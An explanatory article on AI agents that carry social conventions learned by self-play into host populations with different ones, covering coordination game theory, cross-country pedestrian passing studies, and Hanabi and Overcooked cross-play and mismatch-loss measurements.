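# AI agents that carry learned social conventions into populations with different ones

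## What a convention is, and why an agent trained in one group can fail in another

Two people walking towards each other along a corridor each have to move to one side. They pass equally well whether both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, they end up facing each other on the same side of the corridor. Much everyday conduct has this form, including which side of the road to drive on, how far apart to stand in conversation, how long a pause has to last before someone else may speak, and how to decline an invitation without giving offence.

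An artificial agent, a program or robot that chooses its own actions, picks up habits of this kind from the group in which it learns. That group, which may consist of people or other programs, is its source population. The group in which it is later put to work is the host population. If the host population has different habits, an agent that did well in its source population can hinder everyone, even though its skills are intact.

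### The corridor in numbers

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, represents the corridor as a small table. In the table, each walker gains 1 when they pass and loses 1 when they block each other. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, used payoffs like these to study how a society of programs could settle on shared rules that nobody had set in advance. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

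| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps right | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| A keeps left | −1, −1 | +1, +1 |

Now take a building where 90 per cent of people keep right, and send in a delivery robot that learned to keep left. Nine encounters in ten end in a block and one in a pass, so the robot's average payoff per encounter is

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+1) = −0.8.

If the same robot kept right, it would average +0.8. In general, if a share *p* of the population keeps right, keeping right averages 2*p* − 1 and keeping left averages 1 − 2*p*, so keeping right is better only when more than half of people do it. In a building where 90 per cent of people keep left, the keep-left robot would average +0.8 with the same sensors and steering.

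### One equilibrium among several

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of choices, one for each person, from which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. "Everyone keeps right" is an equilibrium because a walker who switches to the left just gets blocked, and "everyone keeps left" is another for the same reason. In *Coordination with independent private values*, the economist Christoph Kuzmics studied pedestrians whose private preferences differ and found that both rules always remain equilibria, although some versions of the game also have equilibria in which people sometimes bump into each other.

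The philosopher David Lewis built his account of convention on this idea in a 1969 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes a convention in Lewis's sense as an arbitrary, self-sustaining solution to a recurring coordination problem. In such a problem, people can coordinate their actions for mutual benefit in more than one way. A regularity in a population's behaviour counts as a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and everyone wants general conformity so long as nearly all the others conform. There must also be an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that people would want everyone to follow if nearly all the others followed it. Lewis added that all this is common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows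 it, and so on. His final version allows for occasional exceptions.

People who share a convention may have different roles in it. The encyclopedia's example is a dropped telephone call. If both people ring back, each gets a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody talks, so one has to ring while the other waits. Because the caller pays, each would rather wait. A group might settle on having the original caller ring back. A newcomer has to learn which role is its own, and that role may be the less attractive one.

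One objection to the common-knowledge condition comes from Tyler Burge, who imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their language is still conventional because they could have learned another with similar effort, and it would have served the same purposes. If Burge is right, people can follow a convention without knowing that an alternative exists, so they are unlikely to think of warning a newcomer about it.

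### Norms, written rules and habits

A norm is a shared standard of permitted behaviour that members of a group enforce by disapproval or penalty. A sanction is the visible penalty or sign of disapproval that follows a breach. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes norms from conventions by whether following them clashes with self-interest. Following a convention does not, since each person mainly wants to match the others, but following a social norm often means sharing, returning a favour or acting fairly when one could gain by doing otherwise. She uses the term "norm" a little more broadly than the definition above, including informal standards that nobody enforces. Where people do enforce them, she notes, the response ranges from gossip to ostracism.

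The same behaviour can be both a convention and a norm. Lewis expected conventions to become norms, because a person who breaks one acts against the others' wishes and apparently against their own, and so invites reproach or distrust. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, and that rational people could keep up a convention without ever treating a breach as wrong. When an agent in a new place breaches a convention that isn't enforced, the encounter fails. If the convention is enforced, the agent also loses people's goodwill, though it can at least learn something from their disapproval about what went wrong.

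Unlike both, written rules have a text and, if they are laws, formal penalties. They often come late, and Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that software standards can emerge long before any regulation makes them official. People follow private habits and preferences whether or not they expect others to do the same. Bicchieri's example is brushing one's teeth in the morning. An agent that brings such a habit into a new population creates no coordination problem, because nobody's success depends on matching it.

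Behavior that the task itself requires is not a convention either. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of four levers and score only if they pull the same winning lever. In one situation only one lever scores, so any sensible partner pulls it. In another, two levers score, and which one a pair uses depends on the pair's history. An agent trained in another group will get the first situation right but may get the second wrong. A mismatch of conventions can therefore stay hidden through most of a task and show up only where there are several good options.

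Many conventions and norms are hard to teach an agent because they are tacit. Bicchieri argues that people mostly follow them automatically, on cues from the situation, and notice the beliefs behind them only when something upsets those beliefs. If so, people asked to list their conventions will leave some out. Watching people may not reveal what they prohibit, either. For instance, the rule against staring at a passer-by is not written down, and a recording of a group that follows it would show little staring, but not whether people forbid it or simply have no wish to do it. Bicchieri thinks newcomers learn such prohibitions only by trial and error.

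### Policies, self-play and cross-play

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. In the corridor, a policy can be as simple as "keep left". In a longer task, it assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything the agent has seen and done so far. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Agents that learn together usually do so through self-play, in which an agent practises only with copies of itself or with partners trained alongside it.

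*J*(π₁, π₂) is the average total reward when one player follows policy π₁ and the other follows π₂. Self-play pairs two copies of the same policy and searches for the π that maximises *J*(π, π). In the corridor, the two copies might start out almost at random, keeping right 51 per cent of the time. Against such a partner, keeping right earns 2 × 0.51 − 1 = +0.02 on average and keeping left earns −0.02, so the learning rule nudges both copies towards the right. That raises the reward for keeping right, which strengthens the next nudge, until both copies always keep right and earn +1. A second training run that starts at 49 per cent ends with both copies always keeping left, and it also earns +1.

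The two finished policies have identical training scores, but in the building where 90 per cent of people keep right, one averages +0.8 and the other −0.8. The score that self-play maximises doesn't depend on the host population, so you can't tell from a perfect training score how well the agent will fit in there. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) give the example of self-driving cars that learn to avoid each other in a virtual world and then drive on the wrong side of the real road. In their own traffic simulation, some training runs produced left-hand drivers and others produced right-hand drivers.

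Self-play has a strong record in chess, Go and poker, but that record does not carry over to coordination problems like the corridor. In a two-player game where one side wins exactly what the other loses, all equilibria are interchangeable. A player who has learned its half of any one of them is guaranteed a minimum result against every opponent, including those it has never met. In the corridor, a walker's half of an equilibrium works only if the other walker has learned the matching half.

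Lerer and Peysakhovich formally define when two conventions are incompatible. Let π and π′ be two conventions, each a full set of equilibrium policies with one policy for every member of a group. They are incompatible if combining one member *i*'s policy from the first set, πᵢ, with everyone else's policies from the second, π′₋ᵢ, produces a set (πᵢ, π′₋ᵢ) that is not an equilibrium. In the corridor, a keep-left policy among keep-right policies is not an equilibrium because the newcomer would gain by switching.

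Even a small task can have many incompatible conventions. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe a speaker who uses one of 20 meaningless symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. Giving each landmark its own symbol allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different codes. If training produced each code equally often, two separately trained pairs would have a 1 in 6,840 chance of sharing a complete code.

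This definition is binary and doesn't measure how harmful a mismatch is. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) works with degrees instead, treating a convention as a set of policies that earn high reward when paired with one another. A policy may belong to more than one set, as a bilingual person can work with speakers of either language. The paper also stresses that some conventions bring much higher rewards than others, so a group may not be following the best one available to it.

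Cross-play exposes a mismatch by pairing agents that were trained separately. The results form a table with a row and a column for each policy, where the entry for policies *a* and *b* is *J*(*a*, *b*). For the two corridor policies, both entries on the diagonal, where each policy is paired with itself, are +1, and the other two are −1.

### Two test games

Much of the experimental evidence on this problem comes from two cooperative games. One is Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, which *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a standard test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5. The players try to build one stack per colour in rising order, and each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another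 player's hand. The group starts with eight hint tokens. Each hint uses one, and discarding a card wins one back. Each card in the stacks at the end of the game scores a point, for a maximum of 25. Three wrongly played cards end the game with a score of zero under the published rules, although many researchers count the points earned up to then.

There are too few tokens to describe every useful card fully, so good players give hints that imply more than they state. If a player points out a single red card, the owner may infer that it is ready to play, since there would be little other reason to mention it. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners reason like this in their first game. Experienced groups also agree on codes, and programs trained by self-play develop codes of their own. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained one such program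 several times. It averaged 23.97 points with its training partners and 2.52 with partners from other training runs.

Researchers use a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about shared kitchen work. Two cooks put ingredients into a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. They share the reward for every soup served. The cooks cannot walk through each other, and many of the kitchens are cramped, so a pair does well only if they agree on who fetches what and which way each goes around the counter. Hanabi mainly tests whether partners understand each other's signals, while Overcooked tests whether they can divide up work and space.

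### Acting wrongly, misreading, and being misread

An agent with conventions from another group can fail in three ways. The first is doing the wrong thing. The keep-left robot steps into people's path, and would do so even with perfect predictions of their movements if its policy didn't use them. A cook in Overcooked who circles the counter clockwise when everyone else goes counterclockwise has the same problem.

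An agent can also fail by misreading what others do. Bard and colleagues describe SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi program that works out its own cards from its partners' hints and plays. The calculation assumes that the partners follow the same policy as SmartBot. When they don't, SmartBot can reach false conclusions, and sometimes it rules out every possible value for one of its cards.

A simulation of the corridor shows that wrong expectations alone can cause collisions. In *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (Siebinga, 2024), two simulated pedestrians approach each other head-on. Each has a plan for its own path and a belief about where the other will go, and changes the plan when the risk of a collision seems too high. Siebinga varied only the beliefs and ran each condition 100 times. When neither walker expected the other to favour a side, there were 6 "sidewalk dances", in which both walkers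 changed sides at least twice, and 2 collisions. When both expected to pass on the same side, there were 3 dances and no collisions. When their expectations conflicted, there were 26 dances and 25 collisions, far more than when they had no expectations. The collision count is probably too high for real people, since the simulated walkers could not speak or gesture. Siebinga also had no recorded dances to check the model against, so it illustrates a mechanism but does not measure how often real pedestrians collide.

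The third failure is that others misread the agent. Hu and colleagues found a pair of separately trained Hanabi programs that interpreted the same colour hint differently. One gave the hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". The hint was legal and literally true, and each program followed its own convention correctly. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives a human example, in which a professional basketball player makes a hand sign to set up an attack. His teammates understand the sign from practice, but it could mean almost anything to a stranger.

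In the Hanabi case, the partner misreads the first program. Misreading and being misread are two sides of the same event, but they need different fixes. An agent that misreads its hosts needs a better model of what their actions mean, while an agent that its hosts misread has to change what it does. It may even need to change actions that are harmless under its own conventions, because those actions already mean something else in the host population.

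## Finding out which conventions differ between the two populations

People who are asked to list their own conventions leave many out, so it is easier to list the situations in which they have to coordinate and then find out what each population does in them. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, offer a good starting list for walking robots. Eight teams in five countries steered robots through crowds and labelled each recording with the situations it contained, such as a narrow corridor, a blind corner, a doorway, a queue, a group of people talking or someone to overtake. They give three examples of rules that vary between cultures and that people seldom write down: which side of a corridor to keep to, how close is too close when passing, and how to yield in a tight space.

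For each situation, a survey has to establish what the source and host populations do, whether one person's success depends on matching the others, whether people take different roles, and how they react to a breach. It also has to establish whether the source population's behaviour would work in the host population if everyone there switched to it. If it wouldn't, the difference is not purely one of convention. *Children Crossing Streets* points out that in many poorer countries, pedestrians cannot just wait for a gap in traffic long enough to cross at a normal walking pace. A delivery robot that waited for one might never cross. At least part of the cause is heavy traffic, which pedestrians could not reduce by changing what they expect of one another.

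### The side on which people pass

Researchers in several countries have measured which side people choose when they pass each other. In *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds*, Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues (2009) filmed 40 volunteers in Bordeaux in a corridor 1.75 metres wide. People walking round someone who stood still slightly preferred the right. The preference was much stronger when two people walked towards each other, because each adjusted to the other. The team interpreted the preference as a self-reinforcing convention.

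*Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment* repeated the French corridor experiment in virtual reality with participants in Switzerland. *Go left or right?* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2019) spaced people around a circle in Beijing and had them all walk to the opposite point at once. *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019) had people in Japan walk around a box in a corridor. *Comparing Visual Motion Patterns for Pedestrian Guidance with Multi-Display Signage* (Mikawa, Fukiage and colleagues, 2026) tracked visitors to a Tokyo science museum as they passed each other between rows of screens. The study tested whether moving stripes could steer people, and the figure below is its estimate for days when the screens showed only advertisements.

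| Population | Task | More common side | Share taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Two people meet in a corridor | Right | 81% |
| Switzerland | The same, in virtual reality | Right | Over 95% |
| Beijing | Everyone crosses a circle at once | Right | 69% |
| Japan | One person walks round a box | Left | 53–63% |
| Tokyo museum | Visitors pass each other | Left | About 62% |

The tasks differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, and the virtual-reality team warns against comparing the French and Swiss figures. The box experiment is also small, with 32 passes for each of four boxes. The most uneven split for any box was 20 to 12, and a fair coin tossed 32 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

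Even so, the gap between France and the Tokyo museum is large, at 81 per cent on the right against about 38 per cent. Suppose each share is the chance that the next person will keep right, which is a rough reading because it takes two people to pass. With the corridor payoffs of +1 for a pass and −1 for a block, a keep-right robot would average +0.62 in France and −0.24 in the museum. Switching to the left would raise its museum average only to +0.24. Nearly four in ten people there keep right, so a robot that knows the local convention still has to watch which side each person takes.

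Individuals also differ consistently in which side they choose. Xiao and colleagues had 64 participants, each of whom took part about 15 times. If everyone had gone right with the same 69 per cent probability each time, a given person would have had a 0.36 per cent chance of always going right, so we would expect no such person among the 64. But five people always went right, and one always went left. Handedness, gender and height had no significant effect.

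Crowding makes the convention easier to see. *A Microscopic "Social Norm" Model* describes flows in Japanese corridors that consistently kept left, a much clearer pattern than the one around the box. Moussaïd and colleagues tracked 2,670 pedestrians in a Bordeaux shopping street and found that they formed two lanes with a strong bias to one side, but spread out almost evenly when few people were about. A survey at a quiet hour could therefore miss a convention that matters at rush hour.

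### Distance, timing, politeness and yielding

*Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska et al., 2017) surveyed 8,943 people in 42 countries, who marked on a drawing how close another person could comfortably stand. For a stranger, the national averages ranged from about 75 centimetres in Argentina to about 140 in Romania. Preferences also varied with age and gender, so a national average is a poor guide to what a particular person will find comfortable. These are stated preferences, and people may stand closer or farther apart in practice.

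Pauses between speakers differ less across languages than anecdotes suggest. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in recorded conversations in ten languages. The average delay ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish, but the most common delay in every language was between 0 and 200 milliseconds. The delays overlap so much that one quick answer is almost no evidence of which group a speaker belongs to. A voice agent that assumes a fixed pause length could still be slightly wrong in the same direction thousands of times.

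Refusals differ in their structure, which is harder to put on a scale. Beebe, Takahashi and Uliss-Weltz (1990), in *Pragmatic Transfer in ESL Refusals*, had 60 people write replies turning down requests, invitations, offers and suggestions. Twenty were Japanese writing in Japanese, twenty were Japanese writing in English and twenty were Americans. The groups arranged apologies, excuses and expressions of regret in different orders, and the Japanese who wrote in English often kept the Japanese pattern, much as a trained agent brings its conventions into a new population. With twenty people in each group and only written answers, the study is better at showing which features to look for than how much people within a group vary. Conventions can also differ within a country, as in France, where the usual number of kisses on the cheek in a greeting depends on the region.

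A survey of yielding in traffic has to cover both pedestrians and drivers. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024) used simulator data and found that participants in Japan waited for larger gaps between cars than participants in Germany did. *Pedestrian Planet* (Alam, Martens and Bazilinskyy, 2025) used dashcam videos from 233 countries and territories to compare how fast people cross and how soon they set off. Written rules can be a poor guide to what drivers do. Under the British Highway Code, since 2022, turning drivers should give way to pedestrians who are waiting to cross, but only 31 per cent did so at the London junctions where they were observed.

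### Why a country is often the wrong unit

Marpally and colleagues write that people prefer to walk on the right in the United States, Spain and Germany, and on the left in Singapore, Japan and India. In all six countries walkers and cars keep to the same side, but the driving side doesn't always predict the walking side. Cars in Britain keep left, yet *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) shows lanes of pedestrians in London leaning to the right. The same work reports that Koreans walk on the left, while Xiao and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which more Koreans preferred the right. South Korea changed its official advice from left to right at about that time, so the earlier report may have gone out of date.

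Differences between sites can also come from the building or from what people are doing there. In the ACME recordings, average speeds were low on both a US campus and a Japanese campus because many people were standing still. Visitors to a Japanese museum walked slowly because they were looking at the exhibits. Someone comparing one site per country could easily mistake these effects for national culture. Layout also affects how people walk. *A universal function for capacity of bidirectional pedestrian streams* describes experiments in Germany in which walkers formed right-hand lanes and kept them through every repetition. When the organisers told half the walkers to leave by the left of the corridor and half by the right, the lanes did not form or soon broke up.

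People seem to attach conventions to much smaller groups than nations. Hawkins, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Respect the code*, put 132 people into groups of four, gave each group an arbitrary colour, red or blue, and had them describe ambiguous shapes to one another. Over the rounds, the groups settled on shorter descriptions. The participants then wrote descriptions for a newcomer. They used 8.0 words on average for someone of their own colour and 8.9 for someone of the other colour, apparently because they expected outsiders not to know the shorthand. The difference is small, but it arose from colours that meant nothing outside the experiment.

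The host population in a survey should be the people who meet one another and the agent, such as the staff and visitors of one hospital or the players on one website. The conventions of their country can suggest what to look for first, but the observations have to come from the place where the agent will work, during the hours it will work there.

### Reading a convention out of recorded behaviour

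To find a convention in a record, you need a baseline, which is a calculation of what would happen without the convention. Walkers with no shared preference for a passing side would split evenly, so a share well away from 50 per cent is a sign of a convention. Hanabi allows a much finer baseline, because its rules determine exactly what each hint reveals. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) uses this baseline to build a measure that needs only a record of games. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) uses that measure to find out which conventions people and programs follow.

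The calculation starts with a single play of a card that its owner cannot see. Suppose hints have shown that the card is red or blue, with a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will succeed. Ruling out every card in view leaves eight possible cards: one each of red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5, and two copies of blue 4. Five of the eight would fail, so the literal failure probability is 5/8. The full calculation also uses what hints have revealed about the other cards in the player's hand.

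The next step is to average these probabilities over many plays and subtract the share of plays that really failed:

convention gap = average literal failure probability − actual failure rate.

In Fukushima and Puphal's illustration, five plays have failure probabilities of 40, 40, 40, 20 and 60 per cent, based only on what the hints literally say. The average is 40 per cent, but only one of the five plays fails, a rate of 20 per cent. The gap of +20 percentage points means the players did better than the literal content of the hints can explain.

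Fukushima and colleagues proved that over many games the gap tends to zero if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what happened in the game, and the partner's choice of action reveals nothing beyond its literal content. So if the first two conditions hold and the gap is not zero, the partner's choices must have carried extra information. That information need not be a convention in the full sense, since a partner who tends to hint at playable cards also produces a positive gap. A zero gap does not prove that conventions are absent either, because a player who plays only cards that are certain to succeed always has a gap of zero.

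### Where human players and trained agents differ

Fukushima and Puphal applied the measure to 425 two-player games from the website hanab.live, involving 155 people and 9,017 plays. The human gap was +26.16 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 24.05 to 28.28. They compared this with five levels of agents trained by off-belief learning, a method in which the first level learns to take past actions literally and each later level can read more into them. The agents' gap rose from +1.57 points at level 1 to +21.68 at level 5. The gap does not measure skill, since level 5 agents had a smaller gap than the people but averaged 24.16 points a game to the people's 18.52.

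Broken down by situation, the totals show which conventions the two populations share:

| Situation | Human gap (share of plays) | Level 5 gap (share of plays) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a card right after a colour hint about it | +40.9 (29.0%) | +40.3 (40.4%) |
| Playing a card right after a colour hint about a different card | +61.3 (2.6%) | +13.7 (0.3%) |
| Playing a card right after a rank hint about a different card | +41.1 (1.3%) | +10.3 (0.2%) |

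Both populations treat a colour hint as a sign that the card is ready to play. At level 5, such plays would fail 41.1 per cent of the time if the hints carried only their literal meaning, but they fail 0.8 per cent of the time.

The human surplus is concentrated in hints that refer to a card they do not touch. In one such convention, which players call the finesse, a hint about one card tells the partner to play another card from an agreed position in the hand. In 193 plays, people played a card that no hint had touched, immediately after a colour hint about a different card. If the hints had only their literal meaning, 69.6 per cent of those plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.7 per cent did. An agent without this convention would wrongly take the hint to be about the card it touched.

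"Concentrated" here refers to the difference per play. Hints about a different card precede only about 4 per cent of human plays, so they contribute roughly 2 of the 26 points when each share is multiplied by its gap. A convention can therefore barely affect an overall score and still be the one a newcomer is most likely to get wrong.

These players are not typical, because the community around hanab.live publishes a system of conventions and teaches it to newcomers. Pairs who met only once in the records, and who appeared in at most two games each, still had a gap of +22.1 points, so they seem to have arrived already knowing the system. A second collection of 1,858 games gave a very similar pattern, but it came from the same website and community. The result describes one well-organised host population, and friends playing at home might have quite different habits.

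The size of the gap also depends on the partner. In an older set of games between 228 people and three AI programs, Fukushima and colleagues found that the human gap ranged from +6.2 to +24.1 points across the programs. Among the trained agents, level 1 doesn't use colour hints to mean "play this", but level 5 kept reading them that way when the two were paired. Level 5's failure rate after a colour hint rose from about 1 per cent to 13.3 per cent. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scores with a copy of itself.

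### Blocking conventions one at a time and together

A large gap shows that players use a convention, but not how much they would lose without it. To measure that loss, Fukushima and Puphal had level 5 play with a copy of itself and blocked a chosen category of play, such as playing a certain kind of card right after a colour hint. Whenever an agent's preferred move fell into that category, they made the agent take its next-best move instead. They used the same 1,000 shuffled decks each time so that luck would not affect the comparison. Because blocking any common move disrupts a game, they also blocked plays at random, equally often.

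Blocking single categories had little effect on the score. Blocking the category that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points a game, but random blocking at the same rate would have lowered it by 0.27. The changes from blocking each of the eight largest contributors separately added up to −0.77 points, whereas blocking all eight at once changed the score by −1.84 points.

This is probably because the conventions can substitute for one another. When the researchers stopped agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the agents made many of the same plays one turn later, with most of the meaning preserved, and the score fell by 2.03 points. When the researchers banned playing such cards on the colour hint alone, however late, the score fell by 5.77 points.

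The most conspicuous convention in a host population is therefore not necessarily the one whose absence hurts performance most. Conventions that do the same job have to be tested together, because testing them one by one can make each look unimportant. The figures apply only to these agents, which had no chance to retrain and might have found better substitutes if they had. The experiment also could not measure how much losing the finesse would hurt performance, because none of the agents used it often enough to block.

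## Measuring the mismatch before deployment

A survey can show where two populations differ, but not how much the differences will reduce performance. In the blocking experiments with Hanabi agents, removing even the conventions that stood out most, one at a time, reduced performance only slightly. The direct way to measure the loss is to have the new agent work with members of the host population, or with programs that stand in for them, and compare the results with what the hosts achieve among themselves.

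### The score table

The cross-play table used for the two corridor policies also works for whole populations. The rows and columns each list several source policies and several host policies. If the game has two seats, each pair should play in both orders, since a policy may do better in one seat than in the other.

The Hanabi scores below, for three policies, come from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026). Runs A and B stand for typical training runs of a "high-entropy" agent, which learns by self-play with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The host is the Will-Hanabi bot, a community program that follows the basic level of the conventions taught on hanab.live.

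| | Run A | Run B | Host bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| Run B | 24.43 | 24.48 | 4.41 |
| Host bot | 4.41 | 4.41 | 21.05 |

The diagonal cells, where each policy plays with a copy of itself, check skill. All three scores are high, so the 4.41 in the corner cells comes from a mismatch. If the newcomer had scored 5 with itself, the same 4.41 might only mean that it plays Hanabi badly. The other off-diagonal cells pair separate training runs of the same method, a test known as inter-seed cross-play (a seed is the number that starts a program's random choices). These pairs score almost as high as policies playing with copies of themselves.

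With dozens of policies, the groups are harder to see and may not match the labels "source" and "host". Sriraman and colleagues find them by comparing whole rows, each of which records how one policy does with every possible partner. Rows A and B differ by 0.05 points in two cells, while the host's row differs from row A by about 20, 20 and 17 points. Spectral clustering treats the similarity of two rows as the strength of a link between their policies, then cuts the network where the links are weakest. Each resulting group counts as one convention. Whole rows hold more information than single cells. For example, an English speaker and an English-French bilingual can talk to each other, but only the bilingual can also talk to French speakers.

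The researcher has to choose the number of groups, either from knowledge of the task or from statistics on how cleanly the rows separate. Sriraman and colleagues also tried letting a policy belong partly to several conventions. This method gives each policy a weight between 0 and 1 for each convention, gives each convention a value, and searches for the weights and values that best reproduce the table. It assumes that any two followers of the same convention can work together, which fails when the convention assigns different roles. Two cooks who both expect to carry the plates will clash even if they learned the same routine. Both methods use only scores, so they can show which policies are compatible but not which habits are responsible.

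### Mismatch loss

A drop of 17 points is large in Hanabi but trivial in a game scored in thousands, so it helps to express the drop as a proportion. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) did this for a whole table by subtracting the off-diagonal average (agents with partners from other runs) from the diagonal average (agents with the partners they had trained with) and dividing by the diagonal average. In one test, the diagonal average was 30.44 and the off-diagonal average was 20.03, a loss of 34.2 per cent. The loss reached 71.7 per cent on larger maps, where each agent saw less of what was going on. Two other games produced no such loss, presumably because the agents did not need to coordinate.

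For a newcomer, the natural point of comparison is what the hosts manage without it. If *h* is the host's policy and *n* is the newcomer's, then

mismatch loss = [*J*(*h*, *h*) − *J*(*n*, *h*)] ÷ *J*(*h*, *h*).

With the Will-Hanabi bot, the high-entropy agent's loss is (21.05 − 4.41) ÷ 21.05, or 79 per cent. The formula does not use the agent's own score of 24.48.

In the corridor of the building where 90 per cent of people keep right, two residents who meet pass smoothly 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time. A keep-left robot passes smoothly 10 per cent of the time, so its loss is (82 − 10) ÷ 82, or 88 per cent. A keep-right robot passes smoothly 90 per cent of the time, so its loss is −10 per cent. A negative loss means the hosts do better with the newcomer than with each other, in this case because the robot keeps right more consistently than they do.

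The percentage also depends on where the scale puts zero. With payoffs of +1 for a pass and −1 for a block, two residents average +0.64 and the keep-left robot averages −0.8, so the same behaviour produces a loss of 225 per cent. The formula gives a percentage that is easy to interpret only when a score of zero means complete failure.

### Agreement between runs is not agreement with a host

Chirra and colleagues tested four existing agents with two hosts, the Will-Hanabi bot and a pair of human proxies. Human proxies are programs that imitate recorded human play and stand in for people in tests. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built these for the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2). The proxies average 23.80 points when they play with each other. The percentages in the table are mismatch losses calculated from the published scores.

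| Agent | With itself | Across runs | With human proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 (43%) | 3.96 (81%) |
| High-entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 (51%) | 4.41 (79%) |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 (17%) | 5.19 (75%) |
| Off-belief, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 (37%) | 5.56 (74%) |

The "across runs" column is the usual measure in research on zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with a partner never met in training. Agents have improved greatly on it since 2019, when Bard and colleagues found that mixed pairs of learning agents scored barely more than zero. The high-entropy agent now loses 0.05 points when paired with another run of its own method, compared with 8.9 for plain self-play.

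That improvement does not carry over to the hosts. Both agents lose about four-fifths of the Will-Hanabi bot's score. With the human proxies, the high-entropy agent scores lower on average than the plain one, although the plain agent's runs vary so much that the order is uncertain. Of the two off-belief agents, level 6 agrees better with its other runs than level 4 does but scores nearly five points less with the proxies. The high-entropy runs all settled on conventions that are compatible with one another but differ from the hosts'.

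Games with more players show the same pattern. In three-player games, self-play agents averaged 24.66 points with copies of themselves and 24.59 with agents from other training runs, but only 7.18 with the Will-Hanabi bot. In five-player games, the averages were 23.70, 23.60 and 11.94.

Chirra and colleagues call good inter-seed cross-play "necessary, but not sufficient" for coordinating with strangers. It is necessary for a method that has to work whichever run you deploy, but a single agent can coordinate with strangers without it. If half of all training runs produce keep-left walkers and half produce keep-right walkers, pairs from different runs score zero on average, yet the keep-right walkers will fit perfectly into a building where everyone keeps right. Anyone with one finished agent and access to the hosts should test that agent with the hosts.

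Part of the gap in the table comes from the scoring rule. Chirra and colleagues score a lost game as zero, which penalizes a mismatch heavily because an agent that misreads hints will play wrong cards. Counting the points earned before the loss would give a smaller gap for identical play.

Zero scores also make the average a poor guide to a typical game. In Dizdarević and colleagues' own tests, an agent trained with Other-Play, a method that discourages reliance on arbitrary labels, averaged 13.91 with the human proxies but had a median of 19. At least half of its games scored 19 or more, and the rest averaged under 9. A user of that agent would see many good games and many very bad ones, but few with scores near the average.

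### Do small differences in code matter?

Training runs of one program differ only in their random choices. Two teams that follow the same published method would also make different small decisions in their code, so inter-seed cross-play could exaggerate how well their agents would work together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with Other-Play in Yokai, a cooperative card game. They made 22 versions that differed in details such as the type of neural network, its starting weights and how the learning rate changed over time. They trained each version eight times and discarded 11 that scored poorly when paired with themselves.

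The remaining agents averaged 4.89 points (95 per cent interval 4.61 to 5.17) with other runs of the same version and 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94) with runs of other versions. Small implementation changes made no meaningful difference, which supports using inter-seed cross-play as an easier substitute for having several teams build the same method. The evidence covers one game, one training method and one underlying learning algorithm. One team also made all the versions, and a separate team might interpret the published description differently in ways that affect scores more than a change in learning rate does.

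The experiment also shows why the number of training runs matters. In one version, three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker than the rest. Eight runs form 28 pairs, and 18 of those include at least one weak run. Treating the 28 scores as independent would make the average look far more certain than it is. Wolski and colleagues used each run in only one pair per version when they calculated their margins of error.

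### Other programs as test partners

A varied collection of programs is the easiest test population to use, and it can run at any hour. Testing with it may reveal that an agent works only with agents like itself, but it is hard to know whom the collection represents. Chirra and colleagues argue that variety alone does not make artificial partners resemble the ones an agent will meet, so they tested only with partners based on human play.

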